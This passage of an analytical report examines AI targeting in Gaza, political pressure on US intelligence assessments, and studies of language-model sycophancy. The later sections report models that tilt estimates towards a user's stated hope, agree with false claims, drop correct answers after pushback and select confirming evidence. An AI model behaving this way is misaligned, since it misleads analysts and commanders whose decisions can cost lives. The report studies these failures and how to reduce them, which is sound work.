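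Ben Daniel argues that AI closed the gap between what the government wanted and what the army's procedures could supply. If the account is accurate, the quotation is evidence of the pressure but not of AI's role, since a leader who doesn't care about targets might have caused much of the same destruction without software. AI probably mattered most lower in the chain of command, where officers still needed a file for each strike and could now produce files much faster. Political pressure can also distort written assessments, though superiors can count the targets on a list every evening.

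The United States also appears to want more targets. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, cite reports that US forces attacked about 5,000 targets within 96 hours in the war against Iran, and that the Pentagon hopes to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. Under the 2016 US rules, routine vetting of 1,000 targets would take about two years. Many targets in Iran are fixed military sites, where the base rate is far higher than in a search through a whole population, so the Gaza error rates don't apply. But the undisputed sites come first, and an hourly goal would still push staff towards doubtful ones once those ran out.

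### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) immediately rejected the account of Lavender. In April 2024 it told the Guardian that Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that it was not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces could attack. The IDF also said it used no AI that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist.

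A longer statement, *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024; last updated October 2026), describes Gospel as a tool that suggests which objects an analyst should study. It says the analyst must then examine the basis for the suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after weighing the expected civilian harm in that case. Under the procedure, neither program may be the sole basis for a target. The IDF says the tools reduce errors, and it told the Washington Post, in a report reprinted by the NZ Herald, that they had if anything "minimised collateral damage". It has not published figures that would let outsiders test these claims.

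Much of the IDF's statement is compatible with the officers' account. The officers didn't say that Lavender launched strikes or that commanders had no role. The IDF's denial that Lavender is a list of confirmed militants also fits a ranked list of probable ones, so it leaves open how the army used the ranking. Most of the statement describes what the IDF's rules require, whereas the officers described what they did with junior suspects in the early weeks of the war.

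The IDF says its rules always required an analyst to independently examine each person before a strike, but the officers say they had permission to skip this step.

The military's earlier statements make its description of the software harder to accept. In November 2023 its spokesperson said that Gospel used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", which sounds like more than suggesting what to study. Colonel Yoav's lecture described a system that rated people by their resemblance to known militants, which is prediction in the ordinary sense of the word, though he didn't name Lavender. Lavender may be a database, as the IDF says, and a separate program may have used its data to score people. If so, the denial would be accurate about what is called Lavender but would still mislead people about the process.

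The officers' account has weaknesses too. All of them are anonymous, they spoke to one journalist, and they differ about timing. By one account, the army approved the lists about two weeks into the war and extended home tracking to everyone on them a few weeks after the war began. But an officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two. The officers may have seen different units or misremembered. It isn't clear how long the practice lasted or how many strikes it covered.

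In *‘NAZA’*, Abraham and Szor (2026) describe their more recent documentary, which draws on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. They write that in many cases the intended target was not in the house. The larger number of witnesses makes invention less likely, but Abraham had already published some of the testimony in earlier articles, so this is not a fresh investigation. Grobman (2026), in *NAZA’s allegation of a system*, objects that the witnesses saw only part of the targeting chain, and that intelligence and damage estimates were inputs to decisions that others made. That is a fair point about responsibility but a less convincing defence of accuracy, because a commander who receives a wrong name with a neat estimate of civilian deaths has little chance of noticing the mistake.

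Human Rights Watch (2024) could not document when and where the military used these tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. The officers' account of hurried checks and a moving threshold is still more likely than not to be true of at least some units early in the war. The number of people who died because of wrong flags is unknown.

### Records that would decide between the accounts

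The most direct evidence would be the sample results and the order based on them, which the officers say approved the lists about two weeks into the war. The order would show whether the army dropped the independent examination for junior suspects, and the sample results would show what reviewers counted as a correct answer and which cut-off they tested.

Investigators could test B.'s account of quiet days by comparing a dated log of the cut-off with the daily number of strikes to see whether the cut-off fell when targets ran short. If the IDF is right that Lavender is only a database, there may be no such log, but then Lavender's technical documents should show that neither it nor any connected program gave people a score.

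The target files would matter even more. An analyst who examined a suspect independently would normally leave a record of which intercepts and reports they opened, when they opened them and why they reached their conclusion. Investigators could check the files for a random sample of strikes on junior suspects from October and November 2023. Finding several separate sources behind each name would support the IDF, while finding little more than a flag and a voice check would support the officers.

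They could also count how many names analysts rejected. If the software was right 90 percent of the time, a careful review should have rejected about one name in ten, and more when the cut-off was lower. A rejection rate close to zero would mean that reviewers were approving the software's mistakes too. They could make this count from the army's files alone, but they would need experiments to measure how well people catch such mistakes under time pressure.

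## How political pressure reaches intelligence judgements

A leader who wants more targets can ask for a specific number, but it is harder to ask openly for a particular assessment because Directive 203 requires US analysts to keep their judgements independent of policy preferences. Pressure on analysts therefore usually takes other forms, many of which look like ordinary supervision.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) separates direct politicization, which means bullying analysts, from indirect politicization, in which officials signal the answer they want, reward people who supply it and punish people who don't. Curlee (2026), citing the political scientist Joshua Rovner, writes in *What They Want to Hear* that this usually starts when a leader oversells a policy in public and then needs the intelligence to match.

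### Orders, questions and rewrites

Direct orders are the easiest form of political pressure to recognise. Curlee, a former CIA analyst, describes one from Baghdad in March 2005. A general who was about to brief President Bush sat down at Curlee's laptop, deleted a graph of rising attacks and changed "minimal progress" to "progress". Curlee printed the result. In a much larger case in 1967, General William Westmoreland reduced estimates of enemy strength in Vietnam over the objections of a CIA analyst. The scale of the Tet Offensive a few months later showed that the reduced estimates were too low.

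Officials can also influence a report by choosing its question. In January 2025 Curlee, then working at the White House, passed on a question from Stephen Miller, the homeland security adviser. Miller asked whether Venezuela's government had directed a criminal gang, Tren de Aragua, to invade the United States. The wording closely matched the conditions for using the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law from 1798, so a "yes" would have supported the administration's case for rapid deportations. But the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for all the agencies, answered that Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, had not sent the gang.

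On March 24, Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told the council's chair to "rethink" the assessment. He wanted a new version by the end of the week that reflected "basic common sense", according to CSIS's *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*. Reuters' *US official's email on gang assessment sparks concern inside intel agencies* (2025) reports that he acknowledged in the same email that Venezuela's government might not have specifically directed the gang. On April 3 he wrote that the text needed rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS" (Gabbard or the president). Savage, Barnes and Haberman published that email in The New York Times. The council's memo of April 7 still said that Maduro's government was not directing the gang's movement to the United States.

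Asking analysts to reconsider an assessment is a normal part of an official's job. Tompkins, in *Addressing Politicization in Intelligence*, argues that neither law nor policy draws a clear line between responding to officials' priorities and giving in to their influence. One useful test is the reason an official gives. A new source or a gap in the argument is a good reason to rewrite an assessment. The reason Kent gave in April, that opponents might quote the document, has no bearing on whether it was right.

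### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons, their most authoritative type of joint assessment. It said Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found that these judgements were wrong.

Two official inquiries examined whether political pressure had distorted US intelligence on Iraqi weapons. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) found no evidence that officials had tried to make analysts change their judgements. It reached the same conclusion about the vice president's roughly five to eight visits to the CIA between September 2001 and February 2003. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the analysts "universally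 agreed" that pressure had not altered their judgements. But it added, in a passage quoted in The Nation's *WMD Commission Stonewalls*, that they worked in an environment that "did not encourage skepticism".

The Senate committee's Democrats disagreed with its finding on pressure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel*. In an additional statement, senators argued that officials had pressed analysts by "repetitively tasking" them to revise their judgements, the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* reports. The CIA's head of analysis testified that policymakers kept returning to the same points, and that an analyst might see this as reluctance to accept an answer. She said that this concerned terrorism, not weapons, and that no analyst had changed an assessment because of it. Richard Kerr, who led a review for the CIA's director, heard informally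 from people who felt pressed, but he considered the questioning normal and believed that nobody had changed a judgement as a result.

Asking people whether they gave in to pressure is a weak test, because they may not admit it or even know they did. One senior military intelligence analyst told the committee's staff that a Pentagon official had objected to the word "assassinated" in a briefing about Israel. The analyst brought the official three Hebrew journals that used the word, but never used it again himself. He said analysts generally understood which assessments the Pentagon's civilian leaders would welcome, though he could give no example of this changing a judgement on Iraq.

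Patricia Wald, a former judge who served on the presidential commission, gives an example in *Analysts and Policymakers* (Wald, 2006). Experts at the Energy Department doubted that aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were for enriching uranium, and they said so in the estimate. They still accepted the broader judgement that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They explained that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say otherwise. Nobody is known to have ordered them to agree, but the approaching war seems to have affected what they were willing to endorse.

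Even so, Wald's main explanation is that the analysts were too attached to their own assumptions. Saddam Hussein had owned such weapons, had used them and had misled inspectors, so they assumed he was rebuilding his stocks. In effect, they required evidence that he had no weapons. They didn't seriously consider that he might have destroyed them while wanting his neighbours to think he hadn't. Analysts also saw more activity at suspected chemical sites, probably in part because satellites were photographing the sites more often.

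This explains the central error better than coercion does, because analysts held the assumption before the push for war began. The assumption and the political pressure may still have reinforced each other, since few people have a reason to check a belief that analysts already hold and their leaders want to hear. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) says that the shift between earlier assessments and the October estimate "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence.

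### Selective release

Three days after the classified estimate, the CIA's director published an unclassified paper on the same subject. Wald reports that 15 of the estimate's 40 caveats were missing from the public version. The estimate prefaced its claim that Iraq's biological weapons programme was active with "We judge that". The public paper dropped those words and presented the judgement as fact. It also omitted an admission that the agencies had "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical stockpile.

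The officer in charge told the Senate committee that he had instructed the drafter to avoid "we" for purely stylistic reasons, because the paper might come out without a named author. Other officials said they left out which agencies disagreed about the tubes so that Iraq wouldn't learn which cover story Americans found believable. If these accounts are true, these choices made the case for war look stronger without anyone intending it. The presidential commission had no authority to investigate the separate question of how far leaders then exaggerated the intelligence, as the advocacy group Media Matters (2006) pointed out.

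In a more recent case, described by Curlee, the release seems to have been deliberately selective. In July 2026 President Trump alleged in a televised address that China had interfered in the 2020 election, and the White House declassified a large set of documents to support his claim. They included raw reports, which analysts had not yet weighed against other evidence. The agencies had jointly concluded that China "did not intend to try to affect the election". One three-page CIA note in the release had no date, serial number, authoring office or description of its sources. Analysts can do very little about this pressure, because it leaves their assessment intact and changes only what the public sees.

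### The Central Command complaint

In May 2015 an analyst at Central Command filed a formal complaint about reports on the war against Islamic State. He alleged that senior intelligence officers were imposing a "false narrative" in which Iraqi forces were doing well and Islamic State was struggling. A second analyst made similar claims.

The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Unclassified Report of Investigation on Allegations Relating to USCENTCOM Intelligence Products* (2017) draws on interviews with 120 witnesses and a search of more than 17 million files. Investigators found no falsification and no "systematic or intentional distortion", but they confirmed some of the edits that analysts had complained about. In one report an editor had changed "flee" to "leave", and in another "slow progress" had become "deliberate progress".

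The investigators took a random sample of 140 reports and compared first drafts with final versions where they could find both. They counted 60 edits that changed the tone.

| Edits that changed the tone | Made it look stronger | Made it look weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Islamic State | 15 | 30 |
| Iraqi forces | 7 | 8 |

The first row fits the complaint, but the difference was not statistically significant at the 90 percent level the investigators used. When they judged the tone of whole reports instead, they found that editing had made Islamic State look stronger in nine and weaker in five, the opposite of what the complainants alleged.

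This is good evidence against a campaign of slanted editing, but weak evidence about what happened before the first draft. The inspector general also found that some analysts withheld assessments they thought would contradict their leaders' narrative. Those assessments were missing from both versions, so comparing the two could not reveal them. In a 2015 survey, 45 of 119 Central Command analysts and managers said that someone had tried to distort or suppress analysis in the face of persuasive evidence.

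Another allegation was that bad news needed more proof than good news. The deputy head of intelligence, Gregory Ryckman, wrote on one slide that analysts should "NEVER" comment on certain Iraqi actions without confirmation from field headquarters. He later softened this to "VERY SELDOM". In *Department of Defense Office of Inspector General Report of Investigation on Allegations*, Fine (2017) told Congress that almost half of the intelligence centre's analysts who gave investigators an opinion thought leaders were skewing the intelligence in some way.

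An unequal standard of proof can make a summary misleading even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose analysts have ten reports of Iraqi advances and ten of retreats, all equally reliable, and the field headquarters can confirm six of each. If only the retreats need confirmation, the summary will contain ten advances and six retreats. The confirmation requirement works like the cut-off for target lists, except that it is stricter for one kind of report.

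The House Joint Task Force (2016), a congressional inquiry, was harsher than the inspector general. It found the command's reports "typically more optimistic than actual events warranted". Leaders had used reports from coalition forces to change the analysis, apparently always making it more optimistic. A reorganisation had also taken some of the most experienced analysts off the daily reports, including some who often disagreed with their superiors. But the task force interviewed only five analysts and examined four selected campaigns, so its evidence was much thinner than the inspector general's.

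The two inquiries conflict less than they first appear to. The inspector general describes a cautious general who wanted high confidence and relied heavily on field officers, whose command was training the Iraqi forces. That could make reports too optimistic even if nobody intended to deceive.

The Intercept reported on a study by the research organisation RAND, based on nearly a dozen interviews, which found that intelligence agencies tend to introduce bias through self-censorship under presidents of both parties. A former military intelligence analyst quoted in the study described one form of this under President Obama as "politicization by omission", in which analysts left out subjects whose results might displease their superiors.

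### The dismissals of 2025 and the war against Iran

In May 2025, about a week after the release of the Tren de Aragua memo, Gabbard fired the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said she fired them because they opposed Trump, according to AP's *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump's daily brief* (2025).

In June the Defense Intelligence Agency assessed that US strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by months, while the administration claimed much greater damage. Betts, in *The Intelligence Community's Politicization*, notes that the assessment was preliminary and that the agency had low confidence in it, so officials had grounds to question it. The agency's director, Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. RUSI's *Missing Intelligence* concludes that he apparently lost it more for contradicting the administration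 than for the leak that made the assessment public.

Curlee argues that other analysts see such dismissals and learn what to avoid. The administration also revoked the security clearances of dozens of current and former officials. Analysts need a clearance to work, so losing one can end a career. The CIA withdrew 19 finished reports that its director said had failed to meet standards of objectivity.

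The administration says it is removing political bias, and analysts do have biases. Curlee accepts that a CIA review found real problems in the agencies' assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election. The agencies rushed the assessment and included the Steele dossier, a set of allegations about Trump, over the objections of senior analysts. But a flawed assessment of Russia is a poor reason to fire people over one on Venezuela, especially as Kent had partly conceded their point in his own email. Betts judges that abuses by Trump's side "far" outweigh lapses by intelligence staff. He also warns that each party may come to distrust whatever the agencies produce under the other.

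The record from before the 2026 war against Iran shows little sign that the dismissals silenced the agencies. RUSI cites reports that the CIA warned, weeks before the war, that hardliners could replace Iran's supreme leader if he were killed. The agency's director reportedly called the idea of regime change "farcical". Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* rejects the label of intelligence failure, arguing that the agencies gave sound warnings but the president preferred people who made the war sound easy, including the Israeli prime minister.

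This reading fits the main pre-war judgements, although much of the evidence comes from leaks. Curlee puts more weight on fear, and intelligence chiefs' public testimony on March 18, 2026 offers some support for this view. RUSI describes the chiefs trying not to contradict the president while still reflecting what they had told him. The pressure may have affected what officials said in public more than what analysts wrote. But leaks can only reveal warnings that somebody wrote down, so they can't show how many analysts decided to keep quiet.

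### What AI could change

No public case shows anyone using AI to distort an intelligence judgement for political reasons. The rest of this section is inference from cases involving human analysts and from how the software works.

AI's most likely effect is to leave fewer people in a position to object. In the cases above, those who resisted were a council chair who refused to change a conclusion, experts in separate departments, and analysts who saw their own sentences altered. The CIA expects its officers to manage teams of AI agents. If one officer can then do the work of ten analysts, nine fewer people would know the evidence well enough to notice an omission.

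Sharing AI tools could also reduce disagreement between agencies. In 2002 the four agencies that analysed all the evidence on the aluminium tubes were split two against two. If all four had drafted their views with the same language model, documents and instructions, any agreement between them would have been much weaker evidence that they were right.

Officials could make a language model leave out a warning by changing its system instructions, the standing text that an operator gives a model ahead of each user's request. The threat of dismissal would not work, because a model has no career to protect. Ryckman's note about unconfirmed Iraqi actions appeared on one slide, where analysts could argue with it. As a system instruction, the same sentence would apply to every draft. Analysts would receive finished text with no visible deletion. Comparing drafts, as the inspector general did, would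 not reveal the omission, because the first draft would already follow the rule.

The person who writes the instructions need not have a political aim. An instruction to avoid the first person and write concisely could remove "we judge" from a thousand reports, much as a style note did in 2002. A contractor could also write a sensible-sounding instruction to treat a listed site as active unless a source says otherwise, without knowing that it affects an argument about going to war. That instruction would reverse the burden of proof, as the Iraq analysts did, and the missile store that became a furniture workshop would count as a missile store in every report on the country's stocks.

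Choosing which data a model searches would give similar influence. If an agency deleted withdrawn reports, such as the CIA's 19, from that data, the model could not cite them, whereas an analyst who had read them might still remember them. If leaders keep asking about one threat, collectors will gather more reports on it, and software that counts reports may show the threat growing even if it is not. The extra satellite photographs of Iraq's suspected chemical sites misled human analysts in much the same way.

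AI could also make some pressure easier to detect. A superior's displeasure may leave no record, but an agency can date and keep the written instructions it gives a model. Investigators could give the model the same evidence under the old and new instructions and see whether its conclusion changed. They can't do that with an analyst who has already learned what the boss wants. The test would work only if the agency had saved the instructions, the data and the exact version of the model, and let someone independent use them. It would also need to include the users' questions, because language models are prone to sycophancy, agreeing with or pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy.

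## How language models favour the answer a user expects

A language model's answers can drift towards what the user seems to want, a tendency called sycophancy. A human analyst who slants a report usually has something to gain or fear, but a model does not. Its sycophancy probably comes largely from how developers train it, and an analyst can trigger it by accident through the wording of a question.

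A sycophantic answer can be harder to catch than an invented claim. *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China* (Walker, 2026) reports that a human analyst relied on false claims from an AI model in the false report about a Chinese ship. A reader can catch an invented claim by looking for its source, but a sycophantic answer may contain only true statements and leave out inconvenient facts.

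### Why training rewards agreement

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it using human ratings. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers to the same question and choose the one they think is better. Developers train a second program to predict these choices, then train the model to write answers that this program scores highly. The score measures how much raters would like an answer, which depends only partly on whether it is true. If raters choose agreeable answers even slightly more often, training will push the model towards agreement.

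People do seem to prefer answers that agree with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with about 1,600 people on advice about personal conflicts. Participants rated agreeable answers about 9 percent higher in quality than less agreeable ones, trusted the agreeable model more and were more willing to use it again.

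The journal Science published a later version of this study in 2026. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that participants rated the agreeable and less agreeable models as equally objective, possibly because the models rarely told users outright that they were right and instead used neutral, academic language. When a user admitted pretending to be unemployed for two years to test a girlfriend, a model replied that these actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

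Human ratings may not be the only cause. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) suggests three others. A model may treat a request for help with an idea as a request to support it. It may favour text that fits the conversation so far. There is some evidence that a user's stated opinion can also override, in the later stages of a model's computation, what the model has learned. Researchers haven't worked out how much each cause contributes, which makes it harder to design a fix.

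### How often models agree

For the Science study, the Stanford team tested 11 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The preprint describes three sets of material: 3,027 general requests for advice, 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The team chose only posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

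On the advice requests and Reddit posts, the models endorsed the user 49 percent more often than humans did. They endorsed 47 percent of the harmful actions. In the published study's experiments, with more than 2,400 participants, people who discussed a conflict with an agreeable model became more convinced that they were right. The preprint gives figures for 800 people who each spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives. Those who used the agreeable model rated themselves about 25 percent higher on being in the right and were about 10 percent less willing to make amends.

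These percentages are a poor guide to how often a model would mislead an intelligence analyst, because personal conflicts often have no checkable answer. But models also agree with users' factual errors. In one test that Batista and Griffiths cite, when users stated a wrong answer as their own belief, models agreed about 64 percent of the time on average, with rates from 47 to 95 percent across seven model families.

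### Leading questions

In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) report the experiment closest to an analyst's job. They generated five years of price data for 50 imaginary hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger during that time, so they knew the right answer. The merger raised prices by 7 to 10 percent in three of the six departments and had no effect in the others, for an average rise of about 4 percent by the end. A simpler but competent analysis that averaged over the whole period after the merger would find a rise of about 2 percent.

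They gave the data to 14 models with one of three requests. In the neutral request, the user asked the model to determine whether hospitals raised prices after a merger. In the second, the user wanted to show that they did. In the third, the user wrote, "I want to show that hospitals did not raise prices post merger." They ran each request 30 times on most models, then repeated the test with the hospitals relabelled as shops, for a total of 2,160 responses.

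Although the evidence was the same every time, the third request pulled the estimates of the newest models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4) strongly towards zero. These models were among the most accurate when the question was neutral. The second request usually pushed estimates up. The wording sometimes also changed which statistical methods the models used. Across the 14 models, newer ones tended to be more accurate on the neutral question but less stable under pressure.

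One objection is that "I want to show" sounds like a request to argue a case, so a helpful assistant might reasonably comply. Allen and Peterson reply that a model could present the findings sympathetically without changing its numbers. Their reply is especially strong in intelligence work, because the official who reads the estimate will probably never see the request that produced it.

Their broader claim, that greater capability may itself make models easier to sway, is less certain because the 14 models came from only four companies. The stability score also compares each model's neutral answer with its answer under pressure, so a weak model that gives the same wrong number both times scores as perfectly stable. Still, the best models they tested were clearly easy to sway.

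A neutral question about the building on the port siding would be "What is this building used for?" A leading prompt would be "Show that this building is still storing missiles." An analyst who has just heard what the defense secretary hopes to learn could easily type the leading one without noticing.

### A search that finds only what fits

Before answering, a model often searches a collection of documents, and the wording of the question affects which ones it finds. Batista and Griffiths describe earlier research on the same problem with ordinary search engines. People who suspect that caffeine is harmful tend to search for "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects". They get results that match their query and don't correct for how they worded it.

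An analyst who asks a model to find reports of missile deliveries to a building may get reports from six years ago, but not the business licence of the furniture workshop there. The model could summarise those reports accurately and the analyst would still be wrong about what the building is used for.

Batista and Griffiths tested the effect of this kind of selection on 557 people, using a version of a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence that fitted the rule.

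A natural first guess is "numbers that go up by two". The sequence 8-10-12 fits both that guess and the real rule, so it can't tell them apart. The sequence 2-8-14 fits the real rule but not the guess, which shows that the guess is too narrow. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its sequences.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
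|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even-number sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instruction (default behaviour) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who used the default chatbot found the rule about one-fifth as often as those who saw random sequences, yet they finished more confident than they began. Confidence fell in the random group, which was justified because most people's guesses were wrong. In a fifth group, the chatbot praised participants enthusiastically but had no instructions about which sequences to choose, and 11.8 percent found the rule. So praise alone doesn't explain the default chatbot's poor result, and the choice of examples probably mattered more.

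The task was an abstract puzzle with little at stake, and the median participant finished it in 5.4 minutes. Real analysts have training and colleagues, but they also have stronger prior beliefs. The comparison between the default and random groups was not one of the study's main planned tests, but the gap is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

### Why careful reasoning doesn't fix it

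The user doesn't have to be biased for this to happen. Batista and Griffiths consider someone who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × p(h)

Here h is a hypothesis and d is new evidence. The formula means that belief in h after seeing d is proportional to the earlier belief in h multiplied by how likely d would be if h were true. If the evidence comes from the real world, repeated updates lead towards the truth. A sycophantic chatbot instead supplies the kind of evidence users would see if their own guess were true. The users don't know this and update as usual.

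Suppose 100 analysts each think there is a 30 percent chance that our building holds missiles and a 70 percent chance that it is a workshop. About 30 of them ask a sycophantic chatbot about the missile theory, and about 70 ask about the workshop theory. After enough rounds of questions, each analyst is almost sure of the theory they asked about. The group's average belief in the missile theory is still about 30 percent, so the group has learned nothing about the building, but the analyst who writes the report may be one of the 30 who are almost sure it holds missiles.

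*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models longer conversations. In each round, the chatbot has a fixed probability of choosing the response that will most increase the user's belief in the view they just expressed. Otherwise it answers impartially. A user who reasons perfectly but assumes every response is impartial can still become almost certain of something false.

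### Follow-up prompts and repeated runs

Users can also push a model to change its answer. An analyst who gets an unwelcome answer may write, "Are you sure? Look again at the trucks." Batista and Griffiths cite a test on medical and mathematical questions in which models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 14.7 percent of cases after the user disagreed. Analysts are also less likely to challenge an answer they like, so mistakes in welcome answers are more likely to go into the draft unchecked.

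Asking a model the same question repeatedly can produce the wanted answer even if the model isn't sycophantic. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. If a share p of runs supports the wanted conclusion, the chance that at least one of k independent runs does so is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If one run in ten supports it, ten runs give a 65 percent chance and twenty runs give 88 percent. Even if only one run in a hundred does, a hundred runs give a 63 percent chance, and software can do a hundred runs quickly.

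Running a question several times and keeping only the expected answer makes that answer much weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose a model returns "missile store" in nine runs out of ten when a building is one, and in one run out of ten when it is a workshop. A single "missile store" answer is then nine times as likely for a real store as for a workshop. But suppose the analyst runs the question ten times and keeps any "missile store" answer. At least one will appear almost every time for a real store, and 65 percent of the time for a workshop, so getting one is only about one and a half times as likely for a real store. A reader who doesn't know about the other nine runs will still take it for strong evidence.

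This can happen without anyone being dishonest. If ten analysts each ask a language model about the same building once, only the one who gets an alarming answer may write it up.

The formula applies to fresh conversations with identical wording. If the analyst rewords the question after each disappointing answer, p will probably rise, and the wanted answer will appear sooner. Because every run uses the same model and the same documents, nine runs out of ten that agree do not amount to nine sources.

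Pressure to find more targets gives people a reason to keep asking a model for them. In *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (Defense One, 2026), a former senior military official said that after about two weeks of any conflict, forces are working through their target list and commanders are demanding more. The article found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI tools affect the people who use them.

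### Tests closer to war and foreign policy

None of these experiments used real intelligence files or working intelligence analysts. The hospital test resembles intelligence analysis because it involves drawing a conclusion from data, but its tidy table of prices is much easier to analyse than a mixture of intercepts, images and informants' reports. The Science and Princeton studies measured effects on members of the public.

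A benchmark from CSIS and the company Scale AI is closer to this report's subject, but it measures which foreign policy choices models recommend, not whether they favour the answer a user expects. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 66,473 questions, produced by swapping the countries in 400 scenarios written by experts. In the escalation scenarios, models chose between options such as attacking, threatening force or holding back. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* adds that all the models were more likely to recommend escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China.

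Because these questions have no agreed right answers, the results can't show which model gives the best advice. The benchmark also didn't vary what the user hoped to hear, so it measures each model's own leaning, not its sycophancy. But the two could look the same to a user. A planner who favours striking and uses one of the more aggressive models will get answers that support a strike, whether or not the model is responding to the planner's view. Researchers could separate the two by giving each model the same scenario from users with opposite expectations.

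The seven models date from 2024, so their ranking is weak evidence about current models. The more recent hospital test gives no reason to expect sycophancy to disappear as models become more capable.

Evidence on later models is thinner. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026) reports that, in simulations run by the evaluation company Vals AI, Claude Opus 5.5 classed a primary school in Iran as a military target 69 to 72 percent of the time. This is a serious failure on a task much like targeting, but it doesn't measure sycophancy, because a model can misidentify a school without any hint from the user. According to Defense One, an Anthropic official worried mainly that the company had not validated Claude for compiling target lists.

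### What reduces the effect

The simplest remedy is to ask a neutral question, and some test evidence supports it. The newest models in the hospital test did well when the request didn't reveal a preferred answer. Allen and Peterson recommend asking the same question in neutral, confirming and disconfirming forms. If the conclusion changes, the wording is affecting it, though the comparison doesn't show which answer is right.

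A neutral question also offers less protection if the expected answer appears elsewhere in the conversation. The analyst may have uploaded a memo titled "Evidence of missile storage", or argued for that view earlier. A fresh conversation with only the raw reports would be a better test.

Other changes to the prompt have less support. The Stanford team found that telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" made it more critical, but did not report by how much. A more critical model is not necessarily more accurate. CSIS recommends training officials to ask precise, logically structured questions, but has not measured how much this helps.

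Intelligence analysts already have a method called analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst would list several possible uses for the building, such as a missile store, an ordinary warehouse and a workshop, and ask which evidence would tell them apart, rather than ask whether it holds missiles. Trucks at the door fit all three, so they count for little. None of the experiments above tested this method with a language model, but the number puzzle gives a reason to expect some benefit, because people learned most when the chatbot's examples didn't depend on their guess. An analyst could get closer to that condition by searching for everything recorded about the building's location before mentioning missiles.

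Letting the model choose the hypotheses and tests may be less effective. *Failing to Falsify* (2026), which studies confirmation bias in language models, cites an earlier small benchmark based on Wason's puzzle in which no model succeeded more than 26 percent of the time.

Another common proposal is to have a second model object to the first one's conclusion. The closest tested equivalent is the chatbot that contradicted people's guesses. Its users found the rule more than twice as often as users of the default chatbot, though the statistical evidence for that difference is only modest. People shown random examples found the rule twice as often as users of the contradicting chatbot. Contradiction probably helps, but selecting evidence without bias seems to help more.

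An instruction to object is also a leading prompt. The hospital test showed that a model asked to argue against a price rise can understate a real one, and a model told to argue that a building is not a missile store might similarly understate the evidence that it is. Its objections are most useful when a person can check them. An analyst can look up whether "a furniture company registered this address in 2024", but "the building may have changed use" is too general to check and applies to almost any target.

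The best defence against repeated prompting is to decide the number of runs in advance and report all the results. Reporting that one run in ten supported the conclusion would give the reader a very different impression from showing only the favourable answer.

### Did sycophantic AI lead the United States into war with Iran?

Three weeks into the 2026 Iran war, Mohammed Omar published *Was the Iran War caused by AI psychosis?* on the website House of Saud. He asserted that AI simulations had projected the rapid collapse of Iran's government, and that AI logistics models had forecast that US forces would secure the Strait of Hormuz, a vital oil shipping route, in 12 hours. According to a summary by Vadrot, Omar argued that sycophantic models had reinforced planners' mistaken assumptions and made them sound authoritative.

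The idea spread widely. AI Productivity's *When AI Agrees Too Readily* repeated it as an example of a real risk, "whatever the specific details of how AI was used". Marcus speculated in *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations* that it was "not altogether difficult to imagine" some Pentagon leaders falling for a flattering model.

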